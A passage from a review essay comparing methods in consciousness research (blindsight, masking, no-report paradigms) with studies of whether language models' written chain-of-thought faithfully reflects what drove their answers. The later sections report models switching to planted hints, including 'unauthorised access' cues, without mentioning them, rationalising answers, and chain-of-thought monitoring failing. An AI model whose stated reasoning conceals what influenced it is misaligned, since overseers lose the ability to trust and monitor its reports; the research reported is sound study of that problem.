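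This is a problem for the contrastive method, which sorts trials by whether people said "seen". When people become stricter, the weakest "seen" trials move into the "unseen" group, where they are among the strongest, so the average signal rises in both groups. Fahrenfort and colleagues predicted this from a simulation and confirmed it in brain recordings. A strict criterion therefore makes unconscious processing look stronger than it is, even though researchers might choose one to ensure that "seen" trials were really seen.

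### Blindsight as a dispute about the criterion

A strict criterion might also explain why blindsight patients deny seeing things that they can guess correctly. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes what may have been the first experimental study of blindsight, in which a patient known as DB pointed accurately to flashes in his blind region and could tell an X from an O. GY, the most studied patient, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight. As a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts, but in some tests he identifies the direction of motion correctly almost every time.

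The usual interpretation is that patients like GY process images without any awareness of them. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that they have a weak and strange kind of conscious vision and a very strict criterion for acknowledging it. One faint conscious signal could explain both their denials and their good guesses. An observer with a d′ of 2, like Ana and Ben, but with a c of 3, would say "seen" on about 2% of target trials and almost never on blank ones. If the experimenter instead showed two intervals, one of which contained the target, and asked which one it was, the observer would only have to pick the interval with the stronger signal. The criterion would not affect that choice, and in theory the observer would be right about 92% of the time.

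Some evidence suggests that the wording of the question matters too. When researchers asked GY whether he was "aware" of a stimulus, rather than whether he "saw" it, he said yes across nearly all of his supposedly blind field. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual findings of blindsight in another patient, GR, but a further experiment suggested that her guesses did not reflect unconscious vision.

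Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that blindsight patients are sometimes aware that something happened. They doubt that this kind of awareness could explain the patients' guesses, because a patient can be aware that something appeared without knowing which way it was pointing. They cite a patient who reported awareness more than half the time in tasks where the patient mostly performed at chance.

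Michel and Lau's best evidence is an experiment that weakened the stimuli in GY's good field until he did equally well in both fields. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind one. General caution can't explain the gap, since he was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field. But his high bets there predicted correct answers less well. He seems to have known that he was doing well overall in the blind field without being able to tell on which trials he was right. Phillips can reply that GY used a separate, stricter criterion for experiences that didn't feel visual. Michel and Lau find this unlikely because people with normal vision are bad at keeping different criteria for different parts of the visual field.

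In theory, sensitivity in a two-interval test should be √2 times sensitivity in a yes-or-no test. Azzopardi and Cowey found that this held in GY's good field, and for moving stimuli in his blind field. For stationary stimuli in the blind field, he did worse on the yes-or-no test than his two-interval score predicted. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two monkeys with damage to the same area as GY. They found no such gap for barely visible stimuli in the monkeys' normal field, so blindsight isn't quite like ordinary dim vision.

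Phillips suggests that the gap arises because GY's criterion varies from trial to trial, which would lower the sensitivity measured from his yes-or-no answers but not from his two-interval answers. Michel and Lau ask why the criterion would vary only for stationary stimuli, when GY is sometimes aware of moving ones. They suggest that it varies because he has no experience to anchor it to.

Researchers disagree about what c measures. Michel and Lau propose two criteria: one for giving an answer, and an earlier one that a sensory signal must pass before a person experiences anything. Some illusions that change what people perceive also change the measured c, as did directly manipulating neurons in the visual cortex of mice in one experiment. A high c could therefore mean either that GY sees something but doesn't report it, or that he doesn't see it.

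Correct guesses by observers who deny seeing a stimulus do not seem enough to establish unconscious vision, and reluctance to report seeing does not seem to explain GY's case on its own.

 Much of this evidence also comes from GY alone, who has a small lesion in his right parietal cortex as well.

### Matching performance while awareness differs

People who see a stimulus usually answer questions about it more accurately. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco point out in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds* that the contrastive method may therefore be measuring good perception in general. They propose comparing two conditions in which people are equally accurate but differ in how often they report seeing the stimulus.

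Lau and Passingham found such a pair with metacontrast in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006). Accuracy follows a U-shape as the delay between target and mask increases, so two delays on opposite sides of the dip can give the same accuracy. On each trial, people said whether the target was a square or a diamond, and then whether they had seen it or guessed. They were about equally accurate with delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but said "seen" less often at 33. Brain scans linked the higher rate of "seen" answers to activity in the mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

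Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, reproduced the behavioural result with 30 students but offered a more mundane explanation. At the short delay, the target and mask fuse into one image, with four small black triangles where the background shows through. People can work out the shape from the triangles without seeing it directly, and may then be less inclined to say that they saw it. The researchers therefore switched to a task in which people had to find a missing dot, where fusing the images gives no extra clue. In this task, 22 new participants said "seen" about equally often at delays where they were equally accurate.

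A different objection concerns bias. Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, found that the effect disappeared when they changed how much confidence counted as "seen", and also when they used bias-free measures of accuracy and awareness. Peters, Ro and Lau (2016), in *Who's afraid of response bias?*, answer the first point with an analogy. If Americans weigh more on average than people in Hong Kong, defining "overweight" as over 50 pounds hides the difference, because nearly everyone in both places counts as overweight. Similarly, an extreme cut-off for "seen" can hide a real difference in awareness.

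The analogy doesn't refute the bias-free result. The result's relevance depends on whether it makes sense to remove bias from a measure of awareness. If every difference in criterion is mere bias, two conditions with equal sensitivity can never differ in awareness, whatever the data. Michel and Lau think this rules out such a difference by definition.

Later experiments by Maniscalco and Lau reproduced the effect using d′ and stimuli less open to the objection about different clues. But Peters and colleagues say that Lau's laboratory gave up this research, mainly because the effect is small. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* reports no evidence of full blindsight in healthy people, meaning the ability to perform a task on masked images without any awareness of them, although it doesn't rule out priming.

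People can also be equally accurate in two conditions while their brains process the stimulus differently. In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, 30 people looked for an illusory triangle in a rapid stream of images. The researchers made the triangle hard to see either by masking it or by showing it 200 to 300 milliseconds after another target, while attention was still occupied. They adjusted the mask until accuracy was equal in both conditions, and still found different neural mechanisms.

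### Choosing the "unaware" people afterwards

Participants as a group often have some awareness of a stimulus that was supposed to be invisible. Shanks shows that if researchers then keep only the people who scored at or below chance on the awareness test and check whether the stimulus still affected them, they can find apparent evidence of unconscious processing where there was none.

He simulated 200 people, each with a single underlying level of knowledge that determined both a performance score, such as the size of a priming effect, and an awareness score. The awareness score also contained a lot of random error. Nothing in the simulation was unconscious. The average performance score was 101, but among people whose awareness score was zero or lower, it was still 64, which a researcher would take for a large unconscious effect.

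The reason is regression to the mean. Many people end up in the "unaware" group because the test happened to underestimate their awareness. Their performance score has a separate error, so on average it lies closer to the mean. If the awareness scores were pure chance, the "unaware" group would be expected to perform as well as everyone else. When both scores are expressed in standard deviations from their means, the expected performance score equals the awareness score multiplied by the correlation between the two. The correlation here was 0.28, so people 1.3 standard deviations below average in awareness should be only about 0.36 below average in performance.

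Shanks applies regression to the mean to a well-known experiment by Clark and Squire, in which people learned to blink at a sound that came before a puff of air. People classed as unaware of the connection still learned to blink when the sound and puff overlapped, but not when there was a gap between them. Awareness and learning were almost uncorrelated when the two overlapped, but the correlation was about 0.7 when there was a gap. Regression to the mean therefore predicts apparent unconscious learning only when they overlapped. Shanks admits that it doesn't explain why the correlations were so different.

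Selecting trials carries the same risk as selecting people, because some "unseen" answers are mistakes. Unconscious processing may still occur. When Shanks simulated a population in which half the people really were unaware, selection gave the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show whether anyone was unaware. A useful check is to select people on one awareness test and then give them another. If their scores go back up, many of them were aware all along.

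### Setting control against automatic influence

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Larry Jacoby tested whether people could control a stimulus's influence on them, instead of asking whether they had seen it. Suppose an experimenter briefly flashes the word "table" and then asks people to complete "tab__". The inclusion instruction tells them to use the flashed word if they can, and the exclusion instruction tells them to use any other word. People who know what the word was can follow either instruction. If it affects them without their knowing what it was, they may write "table" even when they are trying to avoid it.

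Let C be the probability that a person can deliberately control the use of the word, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically. Under inclusion, people write "table" through control or, when control fails, automatically, with probability C + A(1 − C). Under exclusion, they write it only when control fails and it comes to mind automatically, with probability A(1 − C). Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves C. If people write "table" 60% of the time under inclusion and 30% under exclusion, C is 0.30 and A is 0.30 divided by 0.70, or about 0.43. Some of that 0.43 is the rate at which people would have thought of "table" without the flash, so the experimenter also needs a group that is not shown the word.

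The equations assume that control and automatic influence are independent, which may not be true. The results also still depend on a person's criterion, because someone who half-saw "table" but wasn't sure might write it anyway. Still, the method measures what people can do with information rather than what they say about it, and researchers can give the same two instructions to a language model.

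*The nature of blindsight* discusses a task in which the blindsight patient GY had to name the location where a stimulus had not appeared. He could do this in his good field, but in his blind field he tended to name the location where it had appeared. This counts against the view that he merely has a strict criterion for reporting what he sees, because even a faint conscious impression should have pushed him towards the opposite answer. That view might still be right if GY reversed his answer only when he was confident that he had seen something, and otherwise gave the first location that came to mind.

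## Whether removing the report isolates conscious perception

According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, the hope behind no-report experiments was to compare brain activity with and without a report, subtract whatever belonged to the report, and be left with the correlates of experience itself. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. When people report what they see, part of the difference in brain activity between seen and unseen trials comes from reporting.
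2. An indicator that agrees with people's reports, such as an eye movement, also shows what they perceive when they don't report.
3. People who don't have to report don't do the mental work that goes with reporting, such as categorising an image and remembering it.
4. In other respects, they see and attend to the image just as they would if they had to report it.

If all four premises are true, activity that disappears when participants don't report came from reporting, and any remaining differences between seen and unseen trials come from conscious perception or from something that precedes it, such as alertness. Critics have challenged every premise.

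### Checking the indicator against reports

Michel and Morales (2019), in *Minority reports*, point out that no-report experiments still rely on the reports researchers used to check the indicator, so any mistake in those reports carries over to the no-report results. Suppose people tend to say "no" when they see a face very faintly. A classifier trained on their answers will label such trials "not perceived", even when nobody answers. A probe trained on a language model's own answers has the same problem.

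In *A methodological dilemma for investigating consciousness empirically*, Schlicht discusses a patient whose case shows how hard such mistakes are to correct. People with visuo-spatial extinction can see a single object on either side, but when there are two, they say they see only the one on the right. Researchers showed one such patient a face on the left and a competing image on the right. He said he didn't see the face, yet a brain region that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing one. Perhaps activity there isn't enough for seeing a face, or perhaps some other part of the brain's response failed. Block prefers a third interpretation, that the patient experienced the face but didn't know it because he wasn't paying attention to it. Researchers can't use an indicator to settle this, because they would first have to decide whether to count the trial as seen.

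Schlicht worries more about the opposite error, counting unconscious processing as a correlate of consciousness. Researchers who rely on eye-following and pupil responses may make this error, because these responses are reflexes and the brain mechanisms behind them may be unconscious. The eye-following reflex persists in lightly drugged monkeys, which makes this a real possibility. Rivalry itself doesn't require awareness either. Michel and Morales cite an experiment by Zou, He and Zhang in which two patterns competed although people could see neither.

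Morten Overgaard and Peter Fazekas raised a related difficulty in a 2016 comment on *No-Report Paradigms*: people who give no report may still be introspecting and reflecting on what they see. Tsuchiya, Frässle and colleagues (2016) replied in *No-Report and Report-Based Paradigms Jointly Unravel the NCC* that the two kinds of experiment together find the neural correlates of consciousness. Combining them is sensible because their weaknesses differ. A signal that appears only with reports may well come from reporting, and one that appears only without them may come from the indicator used in their place. A signal that appears in both is a better candidate than one found by either experiment alone. But the indicator was validated against reports, so the two methods aren't independent, and their agreement can't rule out an error they share.

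The philosopher Nick Shea proposed collecting many cases that reports identify as conscious, finding other signs that tend to occur together in them, and using those signs as a better test than the reports themselves. Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, doubts that this would settle whether experience can occur without access, because both sides could explain the same data. Suppose the signs fall into two clusters. Someone who thinks that experience can occur without access will identify one cluster with experience and the other with access. Defenders of the global workspace theory already recognise "preconscious" information, which would enter the workspace if the person attended to it. They will say that one cluster is preconscious information and the other is experience and access together.

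Victor Lamme goes further and suggests defining consciousness as recurrent processing, the feedback between brain areas, and trusting measurements of it over what people say when the two conflict. Schlicht objects that many other processes are still candidates, and that choosing one now would decide the disputed cases by definition.

### People who don't report can still think

Block calls the next difficulty the "bored monkey" problem. In some rivalry experiments, monkeys spend hours watching stripes that seem to drift up and then down, with nothing to do but keep their eyes still. A bored monkey might well think about upward motion when the stripes seem to go up, and about downward motion when they seem to go down. Electrodes in its prefrontal cortex could pick up these thoughts, and researchers would mistake them for perception.

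Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their human participants, too, may have silently named, remembered or thought about the faces they didn't have to report, and they call this an inherent limitation of no-report designs. The N2 signal in their study could therefore, in principle, reflect quick, silent recognition of the face.

Block's remedy is an experiment without "post-perceptual cognition", meaning the thinking, judging and remembering that follow perception. Since nobody can stop people thinking, he asks only that their thinking not differ systematically between the two things they perceive. A difference in brain activity between the two then can't come from thinking.

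His model is a 2015 rivalry experiment by Brascamp, Blake and Knapen. Each eye saw a field of moving dots that changed direction every 300 milliseconds. When the two fields had different colours, people easily noticed each switch from one eye's field to the other's. When the colours were the same, a switch looked like another change in direction, and people detected switches at about chance level. Brain scans detected prefrontal activity at the switches when the colours differed, but not when they matched.

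With matching colours, people might have seen a blend of the two fields. To check, the researchers gave the two eyes different numbers of dots and asked how dense the dots looked. The answers tended to fit one eye's field rather than a blend, so rivalry was still going on.

Block suggests that frontal activity may accompany noticing a change, while perception itself depends on areas further back. He grants that fMRI may be too coarse to separate two such similar fields of dots, and that electrodes on the surface of the brain might do better. He is also wary of reading too much into a positive result, because brain regions are so widely connected that it may be possible to decode any information from any region with sensitive enough instruments.

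### Whether matched thinking leaves anything to compare

Phillips and Morales, in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms*, share Block's dissatisfaction with no-report methods but think that his remedy defeats itself.

Brascamp and colleagues compared stretches of time that contained a switch between the eyes with stretches that didn't. With same-coloured dots, both kinds of stretch contained many real changes in direction that looked just like a switch. Suppose a stretch lasts three seconds and so contains ten real changes, and each change makes people think briefly and produces one unit of frontal activity. A switch would then raise the total from ten units to eleven at most, which a scanner could easily miss. Finding no difference therefore shows only that a switch added nothing detectable to any frontal activity already there, and the frontal cortex may still have been active.

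Phillips and Morales think the problem is general. To make people think the same things in two conditions, an experimenter needs conditions that people can't tell apart. But such conditions look the same to them, so even a theory that places consciousness partly in the frontal cortex predicts the same frontal activity in both, and the result can't favour either side.

Block replies in *Finessing the Bored Monkey Problem* (2020) that fields of dots give people little to think about, since nobody watching them can think "there is the face again". He also argues that two displays can look different even if people can't notice the difference. The dots in the two fields move in different directions, and the fields differ enough to compete, so he thinks that people's experience changes at every switch whether or not they notice.

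Block is probably right that people think less about dots than about faces, although he gives no measurements of what they were thinking. His other answer will persuade mainly those who already accept that experience can change without the person noticing. Michel and Morales draw the opposite conclusion from the same scans. They say that, as far as anyone can tell, people's experience did not change at the unnoticed switches, so a prefrontal theory predicts no change in prefrontal activity, which is what the researchers found.

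Looking for differences between percepts has another limit, because subtracting the brain activity during one percept from the activity during another cancels whatever they share, with or without a report. Phillips distinguishes the core neural correlate of an experience, which makes it an experience of, say, a face rather than a house, from the total correlate, which is the whole physical state sufficient for the experience. Frontal activity that stays the same whatever a person sees can't belong to the core correlate, but it might still belong to the total correlate.

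### What else changes when people stop reporting

People who don't have to report what they perceive have less reason to pay attention. In *The No-Report Paradigm*, Duman and colleagues review well-known comparisons of report and no-report conditions and look for other explanations of the results.

In a 2009 experiment by Wilke and colleagues, monkeys saw a red disk that could vanish from view when moving dots appeared. In the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, electrical rhythms of 9 to 30 cycles per second weakened when the disk vanished, but only when the monkeys had to report it. *No-Report Paradigms* presents this as a case where requiring reports could lead researchers to mistake a signal for a correlate of experience. But the displays also differed. When the monkeys reported, the disk vanished about half the time on ambiguous displays, while the trials without reports used displays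 that reliably made it vanish or reliably didn't. A separate EEG study found that ambiguity can affect such rhythms, though in the opposite direction, so ambiguity is a possible confound but not yet an explanation.

Duman and colleagues suggest that mind-wandering may explain the result of Frässle and colleagues' rivalry experiment. They link the frontal region where activity disappeared to inward thought, including thoughts about one's own future. Participants who lay in a scanner watching stripes, with nothing to do, may well have let their minds wander, and the region might then have served a different function.

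In the inattentional blindness experiments, the last run differs from the one before it in more than the need to respond to the shape. People also have a new target, the shape may be less striking by then, and they have been doing the experiment for longer.

Block sets daydreaming aside because it doesn't vary with what a person currently sees. That seems right for comparisons between percepts, where daydreaming only adds noise. But people probably daydream more when they have nothing to report, so daydreaming can bias a comparison between report and no-report conditions. Activity that depends on paying attention would then seem to depend on reporting.

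The objection is weaker when people have something else to do. Duman and colleagues accept that following a spot kept viewers engaged in Hesse and Tsao's experiment. Cohen and colleagues told people after each block how many green rings they had missed, so daydreaming probably doesn't explain the loss of the P3b, though people may still have attended less to the faces. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* adds that many P3b experiments use simple stimuli, such as single vowels or common objects, which should give people much the same vivid experience whether or not they report it.

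Duman and colleagues also worry about removing too much. If someone sees an unfamiliar vehicle and then hears "Did you see the Terrafugia?", the question may lead them to interpret what they saw, and the interpretation may enrich the experience after the fact. Whether this enrichment belongs to the perception is partly a question of definition, and comparing brain activity won't answer it.

### Are frontal activity and the P3b artefacts of reporting?

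Michel argued in detail that reports had misled the field. To report an experience, a person has to introspect, which in his sense means selecting something in the experience for report. Any brain activity that introspection requires will therefore accompany every reported experience, whether or not the experience itself requires it. Michel calls such activity a methodological artefact when researchers mistake it for a correlate of consciousness. Asking for a report may also create artefacts by altering processing before the experience occurs.

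This establishes only that a proposed correlate could be an artefact. To show that it is one, Michel looks for a signal that appears only when people report, and for other evidence that ties the signal to introspection.

Michel argues that prefrontal activity and the P3b, the main correlates proposed by the global workspace theory, fit this pattern. Seven patients with prefrontal damage did as well as healthy people on a perceptual task but were worse at judging their own performance. In another experiment, people sorted pictures into animals and non-animals, and prefrontal activity fell when the pictures came three times as fast. Michel thinks the theory predicts a rise, because the faster task demands more of perception. Complex unconscious processing can evoke the P3b, and because the P3b depends on working memory, he takes it as a sign that something is being stored there. Introspection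 may require such storage, though he calls this link speculative.

Two years later, Michel and Morales argued the other side about the frontal cortex in *Minority reports*. People usually have to answer on unseen trials too, so activity caused by answering alone should cancel out when seen and unseen trials are compared. One objection is that only a person who saw something has something to remember. Michel and Morales responded with experiments in which there was little to remember either way. Van Vugt and colleagues trained monkeys to detect a faint stimulus that always appeared in the same place, and prefrontal activity rose when the monkeys detected it but not when they missed it. In Merten and Nieder's experiment, monkeys didn't know how to answer until after a delay. During the delay, some prefrontal neurons coded "seen" and others "not seen", but only the "seen" neurons responded to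 the stimulus while it was on.

Michel and Morales also dispute that frontal activity disappears without reports. Electrodes on the surface of the human brain have detected it, at less than a third of the strength of the signal from visual areas, so fMRI could easily miss it. Michel and Morales cite several studies in which prefrontal activity increased during vivid dreaming, although Michel had previously cited work in which it did not.

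The monkey experiments make it hard to attribute frontal activity to choosing or preparing a response. They do less to answer Block's objection, because a monkey can notice a stimulus and make a judgement about it only if it detects the stimulus. Block raises the same objection to the electrode recordings, since the patients were free to think about what they saw. The case against the P3b looks stronger than the case against the frontal cortex, because the P3b disappeared in several experiments in which people apparently still saw the stimulus, and defending the frontal cortex doesn't change that result.

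### Signals that disappear and signals that remain

Removing the report is better at ruling out candidate signals of conscious perception than at confirming them. If a signal is absent when people clearly see an image, it doesn't accompany every conscious perception. This inference requires that people did see the image and that the instrument was sensitive enough to detect the signal. fMRI may well miss a weak frontal response.

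A signal that remains after the report is removed doesn't depend on giving a report or preparing to give one, but it might still come from attention before the image appeared, unconscious processing of the image, or an unprompted thought about it. Stockart and colleagues similarly limit the claim for the no-report studies in their review, which recorded from inside the skull. Those studies try to separate the correlates of consciousness from reports that an observer could see or hear, but not from people's private judgements about their own experience.

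## Altering or removing a model's written reasoning

Language models are in one way easier to study than people, because researchers can rerun a model on the same question with one thing changed and nothing carries over from the first run. Many tests of faithfulness depend on this. Researchers add something to the prompt and check whether the written reasoning mentions it, or edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. They can also make the model answer without written reasoning, which is the closest match to a no-report condition.

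### Adding a hint to the prompt

In the hint test, researchers ask a model a question and record its answer. They then ask again with a cue that points to an answer, usually a wrong one, such as a sentence saying that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Reasoning that argues for C without mentioning the professor has left out something that affected the answer.

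*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits this approach to Turpin and colleagues (2023). They biased the worked examples in models' prompts, for instance by making the position of the correct option follow a pattern. The models' answers followed the bias, but their explanations never mentioned it.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) established the usual form of the test by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer before, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, the answer a grading program expects, and an answer obtained by unauthorised access. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Oddly, reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer.

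Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted wrong answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

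DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. The scoring method clearly matters, because Young's second method gave quite different results. It counted any reasoning that contained telltale words, such as "professor believes", as acknowledgement and passed the rest to a panel of three other models.

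| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge often rated it as not depending on his opinion. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a mention alone counts.

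Researchers also have to decide whether to read the model's reasoning, its final reply or both. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final reply did not, and in 11.8% neither did. Young found a similar gap and takes it as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. That interpretation seems too strong, because Young's prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them.

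### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue

Planted hints are artificial, and a model's written reasoning might be more faithful on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead looked for contradictions in 15 models' answers to pairs of questions that differ only in the order of two items. In one pair, the first question is whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second is whether the salt flat is south of the river.

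Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, and its reasoning compared the hemispheres. It also answered "no" to the second question, which reversed the order of the places, in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument looks reasonable alone, but a model that based its answers on one of them would not switch to the other when the order changed.

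Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that kind of question. This criterion flagged 0.04% of 4,834 pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 13.49% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

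A model might recall different facts when the order of the items changes, and reasoning faithfully from those facts could lead it to contradictory answers. This can't explain the pairs where the model used the same facts but switched its argument, which were about 18% of the flagged pairs in a typical model. In about half of the flagged pairs, though, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues think the model selects facts to suit its answer in these pairs too, but the simpler explanation, that it recalled different facts, is harder to rule out.

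They also found bad arguments for correct answers. One competition problem was to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and concluded, correctly, that only n = 1 works. In a separate conversation, the same model classed this step as invalid. The experiment doesn't show where the correct answer came from.

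### When and how an unmentioned cue acts

When a model's written reasoning omits a cue that influenced its answer, that is a failure of report, but it doesn't show when or how the cue acted. The cue might have fixed the answer before the model wrote anything, influenced the reasoning along the way, or settled a close decision at the end. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that such omissions occur when a model already has its answer and then rationalises it. If so, written reasoning should become reliable on questions that the model can't answer without it.

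Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this by varying both whether the prompt contained a particular fact and whether the model reasoned before answering. In one task, the model Qwen3-8B chose among 10 thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled the model's reasoning at least a thousand times with and without it. This gives a minimum for how often the fact mattered:

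R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the share of runs that reach the correct diagnosis when the prompt contains the fact, and p₀ is the share when it doesn't. If the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers in the first case, though nobody can say which ones. The reasoning should then use the patient's sex in at least that many of them.

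Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so it had probably not settled on the diagnosis beforehand. In these cases, the reasoning almost never used the patient's sex or a field labelled "query on thyroxine", but sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and the thyroxine field influenced at least 24%.

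To find out when the two facts affected the answer, the researchers took reasoning the model had written without the fact, stopped it where the model settled on an answer, and only then added the fact. Adding it this late had about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. The facts therefore seem to act mostly while the model is reasoning, perhaps by biasing many steps slightly. However, a model could get a perfect score on the measure by calling every fact important, and the experiments used only fairly small models, with at most 31 billion parameters.

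### Editing the chain of thought

Researchers can also change a model's reasoning while keeping the prompt the same. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several ways of doing this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied these percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue, it calculated 6% and chose a different option.

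They also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The model's answer with the complete reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. If the answer stays the same however much of the reasoning is missing, the model had probably reached it before writing the reasoning.

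Two further edits tested whether the written reasoning helps for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing it with rows of dots gave the model the same number of extra tokens to compute with but did not improve accuracy. Rewording it hardly affected accuracy, so the benefit didn't seem to come from information hidden in the choice of words.

Later work also measures changes in confidence, because a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how far the model's score for the correct answer exceeded its score for the best wrong one, and what percentage of this lead disappeared when they corrupted a reasoning step. On school maths problems, two small models lost more than 96% of their lead. But Gemma 2 9B, which got 99% of a set of logic puzzles right,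 became more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning contained an error, so its accuracy didn't reveal that it wasn't relying on the text.

Corrupting a step had the greatest effect about 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and Ye and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little. However, they also deleted everything after the corrupted step, so their measure combines the effects of the error and the missing text.

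If editing the written reasoning changes the answer, the model uses that reasoning, but the reasoning may still be incomplete or false. The thyroid model needed its written reasoning to reach a diagnosis, yet that reasoning left out the patient's sex. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not have used the text, or it may have corrected an inserted error without writing the correction down. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to know the model's real reasoning.

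### Requiring an answer with no written reasoning

To remove the chain of thought entirely, researchers tell the model to give only its answer, or they start its reply with words such as "The final answer is:". In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) found that removing it reduced LLaMA 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, from 84.6% to 8.7%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 89.2% to 19.8%.

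These drops show that writing the text helped the model, but not that the text was a true account of how it got the answer. The direct answer also doesn't show what the model was computing while it wrote its reasoning. A model that can't write its steps may do more of them internally, or may guess.

Inferring unfaithfulness when the answer stays the same is just as risky. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers mostly stayed the same on questions where the model had a strong initial belief, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common where its belief was weak. When an answer doesn't change, the model may have already known it and then explained it correctly.

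Sometimes the reasoning even lowers accuracy. When asked to pick a film similar to four others, LLaMA 3.1 8B was right 63% of the time without reasoning and 53% with it. Tasks on which removing the reasoning barely changes accuracy are probably the best ones for a no-report comparison. But as with matched performance in masking experiments, equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two conditions involve the same processing.

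### Copying states from a reasoning run

Mehrafarin and colleagues tried to give a model some of what it had computed during written reasoning, without giving it the text. They ran the model on a maths problem with written reasoning and saved its activations at each reasoning token. They then gave it the same problem with an instruction to answer directly. At the last position of the prompt, they replaced the activation at one layer with a saved one from the same layer, and let the model continue.

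For more than 99% of the problems, at least one such replacement produced the correct answer, including most problems where the written reasoning had gone wrong. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half the layers, often well over a thousand replacements per problem. When they substituted random vectors of the same length for the activations that had worked, 20.7% of the replacements still produced the correct answer. The content of the activation therefore usually matters, but sometimes disturbing the model is enough.

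The replaced activation doesn't necessarily carry a solution either. In LLaMA, activations from verbs produced the correct answer 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for numbers that were inputs to a calculation. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked better than those from the last, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they carried accumulated results. After a successful replacement, the model often wrote out a new chain of reasoning despite the instruction, so the replacements may often have worked by getting it to reason in text again.

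Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks in November. For each question, they sorted the saved activations into those that led to the correct answer and those that didn't, and averaged each group. They subtracted half of the incorrect group's average from the correct group's average to get a direction. Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the activation at the end of the direct-answer prompt once to point in that direction.

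| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Direct answer after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 77% | 86% |

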